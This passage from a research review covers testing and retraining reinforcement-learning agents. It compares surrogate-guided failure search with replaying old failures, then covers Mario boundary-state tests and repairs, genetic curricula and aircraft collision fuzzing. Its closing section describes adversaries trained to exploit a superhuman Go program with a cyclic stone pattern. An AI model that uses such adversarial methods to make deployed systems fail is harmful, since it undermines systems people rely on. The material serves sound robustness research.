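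### Robots, and training on the predicted failures

Reductions in testing have been smaller on physical robots. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,331 trials on real robots, with a surrogate model used to select which conditions to try next. This method typically needed at least 20 to 40% fewer trials than random testing.

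Developers can also train on the scenarios a predictor selects, but this may create new failures. Henry Liu, one of the researchers behind the hostile-traffic tests, describes a "seesaw problem" in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). He says developers train on simulated variations of a fault and later meet "another unanticipated side of the same problem". His team now trains on near misses as well as crashes, partly because near misses are about a thousand times more common in simulation.

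He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, measured such a trade-off in robot policies. They trained a failure predictor on each policy's runs and used it to choose scenarios for further training. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the retrained policy failed 16.3% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the original. When the researchers used the predictor to send riskier scenes to the retrained policy and the rest to the original, the failure rate fell to 13.3%. Across 1,000 test scenes, the combination fixed 19 of the original policy's failures and failed in 8 scenes that the original had passed.

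## Parking, walking and driving agents: replaying old failures and searching for new ones

Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor could only choose among scenarios that a random generator produced. Biagiola and Tonella used a similar predictor in a search tool called Indago, which repeatedly changes a scenario until the predictor rates it as dangerous. The search can start from a random scenario or from one the agent failed during training. They also replayed the training failures unchanged, so their experiments compare replaying known failures with searching for new ones.

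### Three environments and their rules

The parking agent works in the twenty-space car park described earlier. The walking agent controls a simulated humanoid robot and fails if the robot falls within 300 time steps. The driving agent steers a small simulated car using images from its front camera and fails if the car leaves the track. Each track is a list of twelve instructions. For example, three of them might specify a straight of two road units, an angle of 15.2 degrees per unit, and a left-hand bend of three units, which turns the road by 45.6 degrees in total.

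Indago makes a variation by changing part of a scenario, and it discards any change that breaks the environment's rules.

| | Parking | Walking | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a scenario | Target space, starting heading and position, occupied spaces | 24 joint positions and 23 joint velocities | 12 track instructions |
| Possible changes | Move the target or parked cars by up to 20 spaces; add or remove parked cars; turn the heading by up to a full circle; shift the start by up to 1 unit | Raise or lower one number by up to 0.03 | Swap left and right; change the angle of a bend by up to 50 degrees per road unit; change a length by up to 20 units |
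| Validity rules | The target space is empty, and the car starts inside a fixed rectangle | Every number is within 0.03 of the standard pose | The track starts and ends straight, never crosses itself, has no bend over 170 degrees, and has at least three bends, one of them at least 120 degrees |

Many of these changes are not small. In a car park with twenty spaces, a parked car that can shift by up to twenty spaces can end up anywhere. Adding 50 degrees per unit to the 45.6-degree bend would turn the road by almost 196 degrees, so the only real limit is the rule against bends over 170 degrees. The walker's changes are physically tiny, at less than two degrees (0.03 radians), but a single change can still cover half of a joint's permitted range. The search also makes many changes in a row. A scenario that Indago reaches from an old failure may therefore be far from it, and the results don't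 give a failure rate within any stated distance of an old failure.

### A cheap model that guides the search

Indago doesn't run the agent during the search. Its surrogate model is a small neural network, which Biagiola and Tonella trained on the log of the agent's own training runs. Passes greatly outnumber failures in such a log, so a network could do well by predicting a pass every time. To prevent this, they gave each run a weight of

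N / (2 · n),

where N is the number of runs in the log and n is the number with the same outcome. With 200 failures in 6,000 runs, each failure would have a weight of 15 and each pass about 0.52, so failures and passes would count equally in total.

The resulting classifiers were weak in two of the three environments. In parking, only 24% of the recorded scenarios that the classifier flagged as failures were failures, and it caught 17% of all failures. The figures were 25% and 12% in driving, and 62% and 48% in walking. Biagiola and Tonella deliberately favoured accurate warnings over catching every failure, because a search only needs to reach some failing scenarios. As a result, the search may never reach the kinds of failure that the classifier misses.

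The classifier also helps to decide what to change. Let f be the predicted probability of failure for a scenario with entries e₁, e₂ and so on. In a technique called saliency, Indago computes the slope ∂f/∂eᵢ for each entry and changes the entry with the steepest slope in the direction that raises f. If the starting heading has the steepest slope and that slope is positive, the search increases the heading. The slope only describes the effect of a very small change, so a large change in heading can overshoot and lower f.

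Biagiola and Tonella tried two kinds of search. Hill climbing works like the local search for hard mazes, but it uses the predicted probability of failure instead of the agent's reward. A genetic algorithm works on a population of scenarios. It favours those with a high predicted probability of failure, combines pairs and changes the resulting scenarios. For example, it might join the target space of one parking scenario to the heading, parked cars and starting position of another. Each search had 5 seconds in parking and walking and 30 seconds in driving, then returned its best scenario for a real test with the agent.

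### Failures found by each method

Before testing, Biagiola and Tonella trained each agent until it passed 100 training runs in a row. They then used each method to propose 100 scenarios, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The parking simulator has no randomness, so one run per scenario was enough. For walking and driving, they used the ten-run majority rule described earlier.

The table gives the average number of failures per 100 scenarios. "Sampling" is the method of Uesato and colleagues, which tests only the highest-rated scenario in each random batch. All the searches shown use saliency.

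| How the tester chooses scenarios | Parking | Walking | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from random seeds | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing from failing seeds | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from random seeds | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm from failing seeds | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replay of training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Sampling did about as well as hill climbing in parking, where most entries are discrete, the rules are few and a computer can generate valid scenarios quickly. It did worse in driving, where random lists of instructions often make an invalid track, so altering a valid track is more efficient.

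Biagiola and Tonella isolated the effect of the seeds by comparing four pairs of searches that differed only in where they started. They compared each pair on the number of failures and four measures of diversity in all three environments, for a total of 60 comparisons. Failing seeds did significantly better in 21 of them and never significantly worse. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant differences, and those would favour each side equally often. So the advantage is real, but it is largest in driving and barely present in walking.

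### When the search returns an old failure

A search that starts from old failures can also return one of them unchanged. Indago's genetic algorithm keeps its best scenarios from round to round, ranking them with a classifier trained on the same failures that seed the search. If the classifier already gives an old failure the highest prediction in the population, that scenario can survive to the end.

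Xu and colleagues measured how often searches return old failures in the parking, walking and driving environments. They replaced Indago's classifier with a learned model that predicts a run step by step, and they counted a failing scenario as new only if its numbers, rounded to four decimal places, matched no failure in the training log. In driving, the agent failed an average of 36.8 of the 50 scenarios their genetic algorithm proposed per run, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of old failures. With a classifier of Indago's type, the genetic algorithm found only 0.4 new driving failures in 50 scenarios. Ranking 3,000 random tracks with that classifier and testing the top 50 found 4.2 new failures.

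Xu and colleagues did not repeat Indago's original experiment, so nobody knows how many of its 42 driving failures were copies of old ones. If most were, the search mainly picked out the old failures that the agent was still likely to repeat. That would explain why it found more failures than a plain replay of the old ones, which found only 13, even if it did not find many new ones.

Starting from old failures may hold a search back when the aim is to find different ones. Xu and colleagues averaged ten of their models together and compared hill climbing from old failures with ranking random candidates. In parking, hill climbing found 14.5 new failures out of 50, and ranking found 6.6. In walking the two were about equal, at 19.9 and 21.5, and in driving hill climbing found 4.7 and ranking found 12.2. The methods differ in more than their starting points, so this is not a clean test of the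 effect of starting from old failures.

A failure can also be only trivially new, since changing a car's heading by a thousandth of a turn passes the four-decimal test. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, therefore counted kinds of failure. They ran Indago's genetic algorithm from failing seeds 50 times on the original agents and grouped the failures by the path the agent took. The median parking search found 14.5 failures of only 5 kinds. When they grouped the scenarios instead, at least half of the parking searches had all their failures in a single group.

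They then added a second goal to the search, so that it also favoured scenarios unlike those it had already selected. In parking, the median number of failures fell from 14.5 to 10, but these were of 7 kinds. The median number of kinds rose from 3 to 5.5 in driving and stayed at 1 in walking. A developer who adds every parking failure from the original search to a test suite may therefore be adding many versions of the same few faults.

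### Why replay won in parking

Replaying old failures found 31 failures per 100 parking scenarios, more than any search. Biagiola and Tonella don't explain this, but a likely reason is that the parking classifier was weak. Only about a quarter of its warnings were correct, while the finished agent failed again in almost a third of the scenarios it had failed before. An old failure thus predicted a new one at least as well as the classifier did, and each change the search made moved the scenario away from one the agent had really failed. The comparison is rough, because Biagiola and Tonella checked the classifier's warnings against outcomes recorded during training, not against the finished agent.

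The walking replay found only one failure per 100 scenarios, no more than random testing. The robot's performance dropped for a while during training, which may explain many of its recorded falls better than any difficulty in the starting pose. Random actions during training may also have caused some falls.

Xu and colleagues reran recorded scenarios with a finished agent in each environment, including scenarios the agent had originally passed. Their counts imply roughly these rates:

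| | Old failures that failed again | Old passes that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% |
| Walking | 40% | 4% |
| Driving | 60% | 6% |

In walking and driving, the agents were therefore about ten times as likely to fail a scenario they had failed before as one they had passed. In parking, the agent was more than 80 times as likely. Each rate comes from a single run per scenario, so some of the changes in outcome in walking and driving must be luck. The driving rates are also hard to reconcile with another reported result, that the agent failed 12.8% of the tracks rerun from the log but under 2% of the tracks generated at random.

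In walking, old failures failed again 40% of the time for Xu and colleagues but only 1% of the time for Biagiola and Tonella. The stricter failure rule in the original experiment and the quality of the agents probably explain part of this difference, since the agent that Xu and colleagues tested failed 6.6% of ordinary scenarios. Biagiola and Tonella tested only one agent per environment in each setting, repeating the searches ten times but not the training, so their results can't separate the effect of the environment from the quirks of one trained network.

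Both sets of results show that many old failures disappear without targeted repair. When Biagiola and Tonella replayed old failures, the agents passed 69% of them in parking, 99% in walking and 87% in driving because they had kept training. If a developer retrains an agent on one recorded failure and the replay then passes, ordinary further training might have had the same effect.

### Agents that passed almost all their replays

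A second experiment is closer to the situation of a developer whose regression tests all pass. Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents on easier scenarios so that old failures would rarely recur. They removed the parked cars, cut the variation in the robot's starting pose to a third, and made the tracks gentler, with at least two bends instead of three and no bend over 130 degrees.

After the researchers discarded the earliest part of training, the logs contained only 17 parking failures and 13 driving failures, too few to train a good classifier. They therefore also trained a surrogate model on near-failures, scoring each past run from 0 (a failure) to 1 (nowhere near a failure). The score depended on how long the car took to park in the parking task, how close the robot's body came to the height that counts as a fall in the walking task, and how far the car strayed from the middle of the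 road in the driving task. They then used hill climbing to search for scenarios with low predicted scores. The table again gives the average number of failures found.

| How the tester chooses scenarios | Parking | Walking | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replay of training failures | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hill climbing guided by failures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hill climbing guided by near-failures | 3 | 12 | 10 |

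Near-failures helped a lot in walking and driving but not in parking, where a long run may only mean that the car started far from its target.

The walking result is the clearest because the log contained 318 failures, enough for a full set of 100 replays. Replay found about one failure in 100 runs, no better than random testing, while the guided search found twelve. The parking and driving comparisons are less fair to replay because the logs held far fewer than 100 different failures. If the 2 driving failures came from running the 13 old tracks once each, the failure rate was about 15%, higher than the search's 10%. The search still found more failures in total because it can keep producing scenarios after the old ones run out.

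This experiment shows that an agent can pass nearly all its replays and still have faults that a search can find. Those faults may not be near the old failures, because both versions of the search started from random seeds. Biagiola and Tonella chose random seeds to test whether the surrogate model could guide the search without using old failures. The twelve walking failures, for example, may involve poses that look nothing like the ones from which earlier versions of the agent fell.

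To measure the neighbourhood failure rate, a tester would start from old failures that the agent now passes, draw random variations within a fixed radius, and run the agent on all of them rather than on a selection made by a surrogate model. Repeating the test around scenarios that the agent had always passed would show whether it still fails unusually often near its old failures. Neither Biagiola and Tonella nor the researchers who later extended Indago ran such a test.

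### Using replay and search together

Biagiola and Tonella advise developers to use both methods, on the grounds that each finds failures the other misses. To check this, they grouped the failures from the first set of agents and measured how mixed each group was. If a share p of a group comes from replay and the rest from the search, its purity is

G = p² + (1 − p)².

Purity is 100% when all the failures in a group come from one method and 50% when half come from each. Across the three environments, it averaged 81% when replay was compared with the genetic algorithm and 68% when replay was compared with hill climbing. Biagiola and Tonella conclude that replay and search are "highly complementary".

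These averages overstate how much the methods' failures differ, because purity also rises when one method finds more failures than the other. In parking, replay found 31 failures and hill climbing found 13. If both spread their failures over the groups in the same proportions, purity would be about 58%. Biagiola and Tonella measured 60% when they grouped the failures by scenario and 67% when they grouped them by the car's path, so the two methods found largely similar failures. In driving, the corresponding baseline was 50%, and the measured purity by scenario was 54%. The genetic algorithm's failures in parking differed more from replay's, with a baseline of 50% and a measured purity of 82%. But they recommend hill climbing as the better search overall, because its failures are more varied.

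Using both methods is still sensible. A replay needs no surrogate model, and in parking it found more failures than the search did. But a replay may find little once the old failures have stopped recurring, as with the second set of agents.

The evidence covers only three simulated environments, and the number of failures found also depends on the range of scenarios the tester allows. When Biagiola and Tonella dropped the rule that a track must have at least three bends, including one of at least 120 degrees, the genetic algorithm with random changes and random seeds found 3 driving failures per 100 scenarios instead of 6. Xu and colleagues cite later work by Bartlett's group that compared five types of surrogate model in the same environments and found that none was best in all of them.

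### Blocks of failures and isolated points

Whether an old failure helps a tester find others depends on how failures are distributed among the possible scenarios. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, mapped failures in three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and driving a car out of a valley. Only two or four numbers define each scenario, so up to 100,000 evenly spread tests can cover the range fairly well. They tested three agents per task, each trained with a different algorithm.

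Many failures formed solid blocks, which tended to appear in similar places for all three agents on the same task. The pole-balancing agents, for instance, tended to fail when the cart started near the edge of its range. Lin and colleagues also found isolated failures among scenarios that the agents passed.

A search that starts from an old failure will quickly find more if that failure lies inside a block, because many of its variations fail too. If the failure is an isolated point, nearly all its variations pass and the search has little to find. A passing replay doesn't show which kind of failure it was. It may mean that the whole fault has gone, if the failure was an isolated point, or that training has repaired one spot in a block and left the rest, as in the invented braking example.

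Searches that concentrate on known failures can also miss whole blocks of failures. One rival method that Lin and colleagues tested keeps altering a failure once it has found one. In the pole-balancing task, it found many failures but none in one region where other methods found them. Lin and colleagues' own method spreads its tests as evenly as it can and starts with the conditions a person would expect to be hardest. It needed an average of 63 tests to find a first failure in pole-balancing, compared with 492 for random testing. In walking, it needed 525 tests, compared with 1,261 for random testing.

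Nobody has a comparable map for the walking agent. Its scenarios are described by 47 numbers, and trying just two values of each would take about 140 trillion tests, so Lin and colleagues left it out of their maps. The blocks and isolated points in two or four dimensions are only suggestive evidence of what surrounds a walker's old failures.

### Checking solvability by further training

The validity rules don't guarantee that a scenario is solvable, so Biagiola and Tonella checked the failing scenarios by continuing to train each agent on them. The agents learned to pass them in all three environments, regardless of which method had found the failures.

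This is a stronger check than the one Betten and colleagues use, because further training can remove a weakness that existing policies share, but it takes more computation. If an agent had failed to learn a scenario, the tester still wouldn't know whether the scenario was impossible or the training had been too short. Lin and colleagues similarly trained a stronger agent for each of their three simple tasks and confirmed that it could pass the scenarios the tested agents had failed.

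Developers also repair agents by continuing to train them on known failures. Biagiola and Tonella report that the retrained agents passed the scenarios they had practised on, which is enough for a solvability check. They don't report how those agents did on variations of the same scenarios, or on scenarios the original agents had passed, so it's unclear whether the agents learned to park, walk and drive better or memorised a few hundred fixes.

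## Game and control agents tested and retrained close to failure

Researchers working with video games, simulated walkers and aircraft have also retrained agents on failures found in testing, then retested them more widely than Biagiola and Tonella did. To show whether retraining fixed more than those particular failures, a retest must include variations of them or a new search for failures.

### Boundary states in Super Mario Bros.

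In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. from screen images. The player's character, Mario, has to reach the right-hand end of a level without falling into a pit or running into an enemy. Before testing any agent, the researchers had a simple search program find a way through the level. It used depth-first search, which follows one line of play as far as possible before trying another:

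1. From the current state, try an action not yet tried there, either running or jumping to the right.
2. If Mario survives, continue from the new state.
3. If Mario dies, go back to the latest state that still has an untried action.
4. When Mario reaches the end of the level, save the actions as the reference route.

A boundary state is a state on the reference route that the search had to return to because whatever it tried first from there led to Mario's death. At least one choice at that point is fatal, but Mario can still survive by following the rest of the reference route, so the scenario is solvable.

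To test an agent, the tester replays the reference route up to a boundary state and then lets the agent play for 40 steps. The agent fails the test if Mario loses a life. Tappler and colleagues ran every test ten times and also built two larger test suites around the same states. In one of these, the interval suite, the agent also takes over a few steps before or after the boundary state. These starting points all lie on the reference route, because an agent that starts off the route may already be unable to avoid losing a life.

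In the other suite, the tests start k steps before each boundary state and run every possible sequence of k actions before the agent takes over. With two actions and k = 2, this gives four tests per boundary state. The researchers discard a test if Mario always dies before the agent takes over, but some of the remaining tests may be impossible to pass because Mario is alive but already falling into a pit at that point.

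### An invented example: one jump over a pit

Suppose Mario stands on a row of numbered squares with a pit covering squares 11 to 13. Running moves him one square right, and jumping moves him five. He can clear the pit by jumping from square 9, landing on 14, or from square 10, landing on 15. A jump from square 8 ends in the pit.

A search that tries running first reaches square 10, runs into the pit, returns to square 10 and jumps, so square 10 is the boundary state. The table shows what happens to two agents that take over at different squares. One jumps once the pit is within three squares, and the other jumps only from square 9.

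| Agent takes over at | Jumps within three squares of the pit | Jumps only from square 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Square 8 | Jumps at once and dies | Runs one square, jumps and survives |
| Square 9 | Jumps and survives | Jumps and survives |
| Square 10 | Jumps and survives | Runs on and dies |

In ordinary play, Mario runs in from the left, so the first agent jumps from square 8 and dies every time, while the second always survives. But a tester who uses only square 10 would pass the first agent and fail the second. That test measures whether an agent can recover from a position it may never reach by itself, so its failure rate is not a substitute for the failure rate in ordinary play.

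The boundary states also depend on the order in which the search tries actions. A search that starts on square 1 and tries jumping first would jump to square 6, then find that jumps from squares 6, 7 and 8 are fatal before succeeding from square 9. It would give three boundary states, none of them square 10.

### How often the Mario agents failed

Tappler and colleagues trained their main agents for 80,000 episodes, or attempts at the level. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the tests that started exactly at a boundary state. Another agent, which could also run slowly and press up or down, failed about 38% of them. Both agents could perform every move on the reference route, so the second agent's failures were not due to missing actions.

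At the third and fourth boundary states, the interval suite exposed fatal mistakes by the second agent that the tests starting exactly on the boundary had missed. The researchers combined the results for all starting points in an interval, so it's unclear whether the agent did worse when it took over earlier or later. The agent had the least trouble at the early boundary states, which it had visited most often in training.

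More training did not help all agents equally. Across the agents, test suites and four stages of training, higher reward tended to go with fewer failures (correlation −0.7). But after 20,000 episodes the safest agent earned the least reward, and after 80,000 the safest agent earned the most. In the game's second level, even the safest agent failed nearly every test at several boundary states after 80,000 episodes.

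Training can also change where an agent fails. The researchers trained another version of the 38% agent, rewarding it only for finishing a section, defeating an enemy or collecting a power-up. It played safely at the twelfth boundary state, where the original had made fatal mistakes, but did worse than the original at most of the others. The new version had at most half as much training, so the change in reward may not be the only cause.

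In all these tests, the search chooses starting states without considering the agent's own failures. The tests show how agents perform close to danger, but finding out whether fixing one failure also helps in similar scenarios requires retraining the agent and testing it again.

### Repairing the Mario agents

Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, retrained agents that had failed tests of this kind. They used fuzzing, a software-testing technique that runs a program on many randomly altered inputs, in this case lists of Mario's actions. The fuzzer started with the reference route, inserted, removed or replaced actions, and joined the beginning of one list to the end of another. It favoured lists that earned a lot of reward and reached new states. The successful lists from 5,000 simulated runs became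 demonstrations for the agent.

For each boundary state where the agent had failed, the researchers selected the parts of the demonstrations in which Mario was within the horizontal distance of that state that he typically covers during one test. The agent trained on a mixture of these demonstrations and its own play, with the share of demonstrations rising gradually from zero to one half. It then practised for another 5,000 episodes. The agent therefore saw many ways through each dangerous stretch, not just a correction of one recorded failure.

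The retest was narrower than the training because it reused the original boundary states. The only variation came from replacing the agent's choice with a random action 1% of the time. At that rate, about two-thirds of 40-step tests, the length used in the earlier study, would contain no random action. Like the sticky actions in the maze experiments, these random actions don't change the scenario itself.

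In the third level, the first round of repair cut the failure rate on the 31 tests almost to zero. The agents still earned little reward, because they were dying at a point that the suite did not test. Judged only by the tests, the repair would have seemed nearly complete. The original agents had made little progress through this level, so the repair may have revealed this weakness rather than created it. The researchers noticed the problem from the length of the agents' ordinary runs and added demonstrations from around the point where the agents were dying. After a second round, reward rose well above its original level and the test failure rate stayed low.

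The fourth level gives clearer evidence of new failures, because the original agent already earned a high reward there and failed only some of the 16 tests. The first repair fixed most of those failures, but the agent began to fail other tests, and the overall failure rate rose. Its reward also became unstable. A second round of repair removed most of the failures, leaving one test that still failed in three of the five repetitions. The suite detected the new failures only because they occurred at other boundary states. It might have missed them between those states, as it missed the weak point in the third level.

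Extra practice doesn't explain the improvement. Further training with a similar total number of simulated runs but no demonstrations did not lower the failure rate in the third level and raised it in the fourth. But for each level, all five repetitions of the repair started from the same trained agent, so they don't show how well the method works on other agents.

Tappler and colleagues also repaired an agent that had to cross three rooms without stepping into lava. They report that its failure rate fell from 16% to 0.62% and that it reached the goal in fewer steps. However, the accompanying chart only goes up to 3%, so the 16% may be a misprint for 1.6%. The reduction would then be about 2.6-fold instead of 26-fold.

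### Starting training runs from bug states

During training, developers can also look for states where the agent performs poorly and start some of the remaining training runs from those states. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this in six simple games and driving simulations. They define a bug state as one in which the agent earns less reward than it could.

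The method finds bugs without knowing the best possible reward by comparing pairs of states. An easier state "relaxes" a harder one if every solution to the harder state also works in the easier one. For example, removing an obstacle from a road might make it easier without ruling out any safe route. An agent should then earn at least as much reward on the easier road. If it earns less in all N paired runs, the easier state counts as a bug.

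The agent's results in the harder state show that it could have done better in the easier one, so the researchers don't need a separate solvability check. But the method misses states in which the agent does equally badly on both versions. Eniser's group had found that agents can pass a hard task and fail an easier one, and Lin and colleagues cite this as a reason to spread tests widely instead of trying only the hardest cases.

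Before training, a fuzzer generated a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs. The researchers then tested the agent on this pool after every 2% of training and added the bug states to a collection. A state that turned up in several rounds entered the collection several times, so the agent practised it more often. Each new training run started from the collection with probability

p = α(1 − Δ),

where α is usually 0.5 and Δ is the average change in reward from one run to the next, after dividing every reward by the largest. If three runs earn 8, 10 and 9, the scaled rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0.9. The average change is then 0.15, and p is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. When the agent's performance is unstable, it therefore spends less time on bug states.

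Among agents with similar rewards, the method clearly reduced the number of bugs in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and in motorway driving. It helped slightly in two grid games and had mixed results for driving through a junction and for a two-legged walker. Overall, training from bug states produced high-reward agents slightly less often. Eniser and colleagues suspect that agents on difficult tasks forget how to handle ordinary starts while practising bug states, and that agents on tasks with few bugs overfit to those bugs.

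The bug counts can't show whether the improvement extends to other states, because they come from the same pool of states that supplied the starting points for training. An agent could lower its count by memorising responses to a few hundred states. A bug state also isn't necessarily a failing scenario, because it is defined only in terms of reward.

In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues use bugs found by testing to choose between trained policies. Memorisation is less of a concern if those bugs were not used in training.

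### Breeding new scenarios from current failures

Song and Schneider (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, tested their agents on fresh random scenarios. Their method searches for failures, as Ruderman and colleagues did by editing mazes, but it uses them for training as well as testing. A scenario is a list of numbers describing, for instance, the obstacles on a walking course. Each round of training works as follows:

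1. Generate 100 random scenarios and run the current agent on them.
2. Save the scenarios it fails.
3. Make new scenarios by swapping random sections between pairs of failed ones.
4. With a probability of 10%, swap a section of a new scenario with one from a random scenario.
5. Run the agent on the new scenarios, and repeat the process until there are enough failures.
6. Train the agent on the saved failures, then begin again with the updated agent.

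Many of the training scenarios share sections, so they are variations on scenarios the agent currently fails. Song and Schneider compared this "genetic curriculum" with ordinary training on five tasks. In four of them, a motor, engine or joint could lose part of its power during the run. The table gives average failure rates on 1,000 new scenarios for the obstacle course and 2,500 for the other tasks.

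| Task | Ordinary training | Genetic curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, random obstacles | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Two-legged walker, motor faults | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Lunar lander, engine faults | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Loaded walking robot, joint faults | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Loaded hopping robot, joint faults | 13.0% | 7.3% |

Song and Schneider describe their agents as two to eight times less likely to fail (the unrounded range is 1.7 to 8.1). The evidence is strong for the obstacle course and the lander. For the other three tasks, the differences are at most about twice their standard error, so chance could explain some of them.

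Average reward under ordinary conditions was higher than with ordinary training in four tasks and 0.3% lower in the fifth. Running the agent on candidate scenarios requires extra simulation. In the lander task, the agent trained this way learned more slowly at first for a given amount of simulation, but it kept improving for longer and ended up performing better.

The tests used new scenarios, so memorising the training scenarios can't explain these gains. But the test scenarios were random and covered the whole range of a task, not just the area around earlier failures. The overall failure rate could fall even if the agent still failed in scenarios close to a few of its earlier failures, or began to fail in some that it used to pass.

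### Training on one failure or on variations

Song and Schneider also compared several ways of choosing training scenarios for the obstacle course. They measured the distance between successive scenarios by counting how many numbers they would have to change, add or remove to turn one into the next. A distance of zero means the agent trains on the same course again.

| Training scenarios | Average distance | Failure rate on new courses |
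|---|---|---|
| Random courses (ordinary training) | 22.7 | 10.2% |
| Genetic curriculum | 10.6 | 4.0% |
| Genetic curriculum without new random sections | 10.4 | 8.5% |
| Genetic curriculum without swaps between failures | 20.9 | 17.6% |
| Random courses that the agent fails | 23.3 | 24.5% |
| A single course that the agent fails | 0 | 33.3% |

Agents that practised a single failing course failed new ones more than three times as often as agents with ordinary training, and their average reward fell from 292 to 99. Training on a varied set of unrelated failures also hurt performance. Song and Schneider conclude that the training courses should be similar enough for a skill learned on one to help with another, but varied enough to cover the task.

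Similarity may not be the whole explanation, since breeding can also change the courses' length and difficulty. According to the paper, shorter scenarios are more likely to become parents, although its printed formula favours longer ones. A lack of easy practice can't fully explain the poor results either, because the successful genetic curriculum also consists of courses the agent fails.

This comparison comes closer than any other here to directly testing training on exact failures against training on variations, but it doesn't reproduce how developers usually repair an agent. Song and Schneider selected scenarios this way throughout training, whereas a developer usually starts with a finished agent. Retraining that agent briefly on one crash, along with plenty of ordinary driving, may do much less damage. The failure rates were also measured on new random courses, so they don't show whether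 practice on one course helped with very similar ones.

Two other results from the same paper suggest a similar conclusion. When Song and Schneider trained a new agent from scratch on a scenario that a previously trained agent always failed, the new agent learned to pass it. Yet they struggled to train any agent that could pass all the scenarios. They also tested POET, a rival method that evolves courses and agents together. Its agents earned a reward of about 250 on the courses they had trained on but only 25 on random courses, where they failed 85% of the time.

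A correction for one failed action may not work even on the next attempt. In an example from *FAR* (2026), a robot pushes a can away while trying to grasp it. One correction method steers the robot away from its previous action, which may no longer help because the can has moved. The paper's method instead updates the policy around the moment of contact, and the robot grasps the can on its second attempt.

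### Searching again after a repair

In *MDPFuzz*, Pang and colleagues (2021) repaired an aircraft collision-avoidance system and then ran a fresh search for collisions. The system, a version of ACAS Xu, uses 45 neural networks to choose between turning and keeping course. The search repeatedly altered the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, keeping each scenario solvable, and found 139 collisions in 12 hours.

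The researchers then retrained the networks on 13,600 frames from runs that had ended in a collision and another 13,600 from random runs. They labelled the dangerous frames by hand with actions that would avoid the collision. A new 12-hour search with the same settings found 29 collisions, 79% fewer than before. Average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74.

Ordinary variation between searches is unlikely to explain this drop, because three searches of the original system found 136 collisions on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. Memorising the exact starting positions is also unlikely to explain it, because the second search did not just replay the old collisions. The repair almost certainly also helped in at least some similar scenarios.

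It is harder to judge how far the improvement spread, because Pang and colleagues don't report whether the remaining 29 collisions were close to the old ones or in places where the original system had been safe. The number of collisions also depends on which scenarios the search covers, so a 79% drop in the count doesn't mean that the failure rate fell by 79%. The training data also included the correct action for each dangerous frame, which developers may not have for more complicated agents.

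### The comparison still missing

None of these studies measured the failure rate in scenarios close to each repaired failure, both before and after the repair. The Mario tests reuse the old boundary states, the bug counts come from the training pool, and the walking and aircraft studies test much wider ranges of scenarios.

None of these studies compared copies of one finished agent retrained for the same amount of practice, some on an exact failure and others on its variations. Such an experiment would need to test both groups on the same held-out variations to compare the two repairs. It would also need to test them on a sample of scenarios the agent passed before retraining, to detect new failures. The obstacle-course results suggest that retraining on variations would work better, but they don't show how many variations a developer needs or how different these should be.

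Some robotics researchers now build variations into the repair process. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), an AI agent writes a program to correct a robot's failure and tries it on a few representative cases. If the program works, the agent tries it on more starting states from the same group of failures, and the successful runs can then serve as training data for the robot's policy. This testing catches corrections that work in only one scene, but a policy trained on those runs could still fail on variations that the program handled.

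## Go programs trained against a known losing pattern

Researchers retrained KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human, on many variations of a known failure. They then trained new adversaries (agents trained to make another agent fail) to look for variations that still worked. Most of the studies of game and control agents did not do this. KataGo's failure involves stones that form a ring, and more than three years of countermeasures have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

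### Groups, capture and rings

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes its stones. Some groups are permanently safe because they enclose two separate empty points, called eyes, and the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

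Sometimes a group forms a ring around a few enemy stones. The stones inside are then at risk of capture, and the ring may be too if the enemy also surrounds it from the outside. Whichever group loses its last liberty first comes off the board. The ring's owner can usually save it easily by capturing the stones inside first.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explained in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026) that the network takes a board position and outputs plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The search plays out those moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and revises the first estimate. The network plays better with the search than alone, so KataGo plays games against itself using both and then trains the network to predict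 the stronger play.

Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Its December 2023 network needed only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level. Most of the results below come from 4,096 or 65,536 visits, so the losses can't be due to KataGo searching less than it normally needs to play well.

### The cyclic strategy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won 97% of games against KataGo's 2022 network at 4,096 visits, and 72% at ten million visits.

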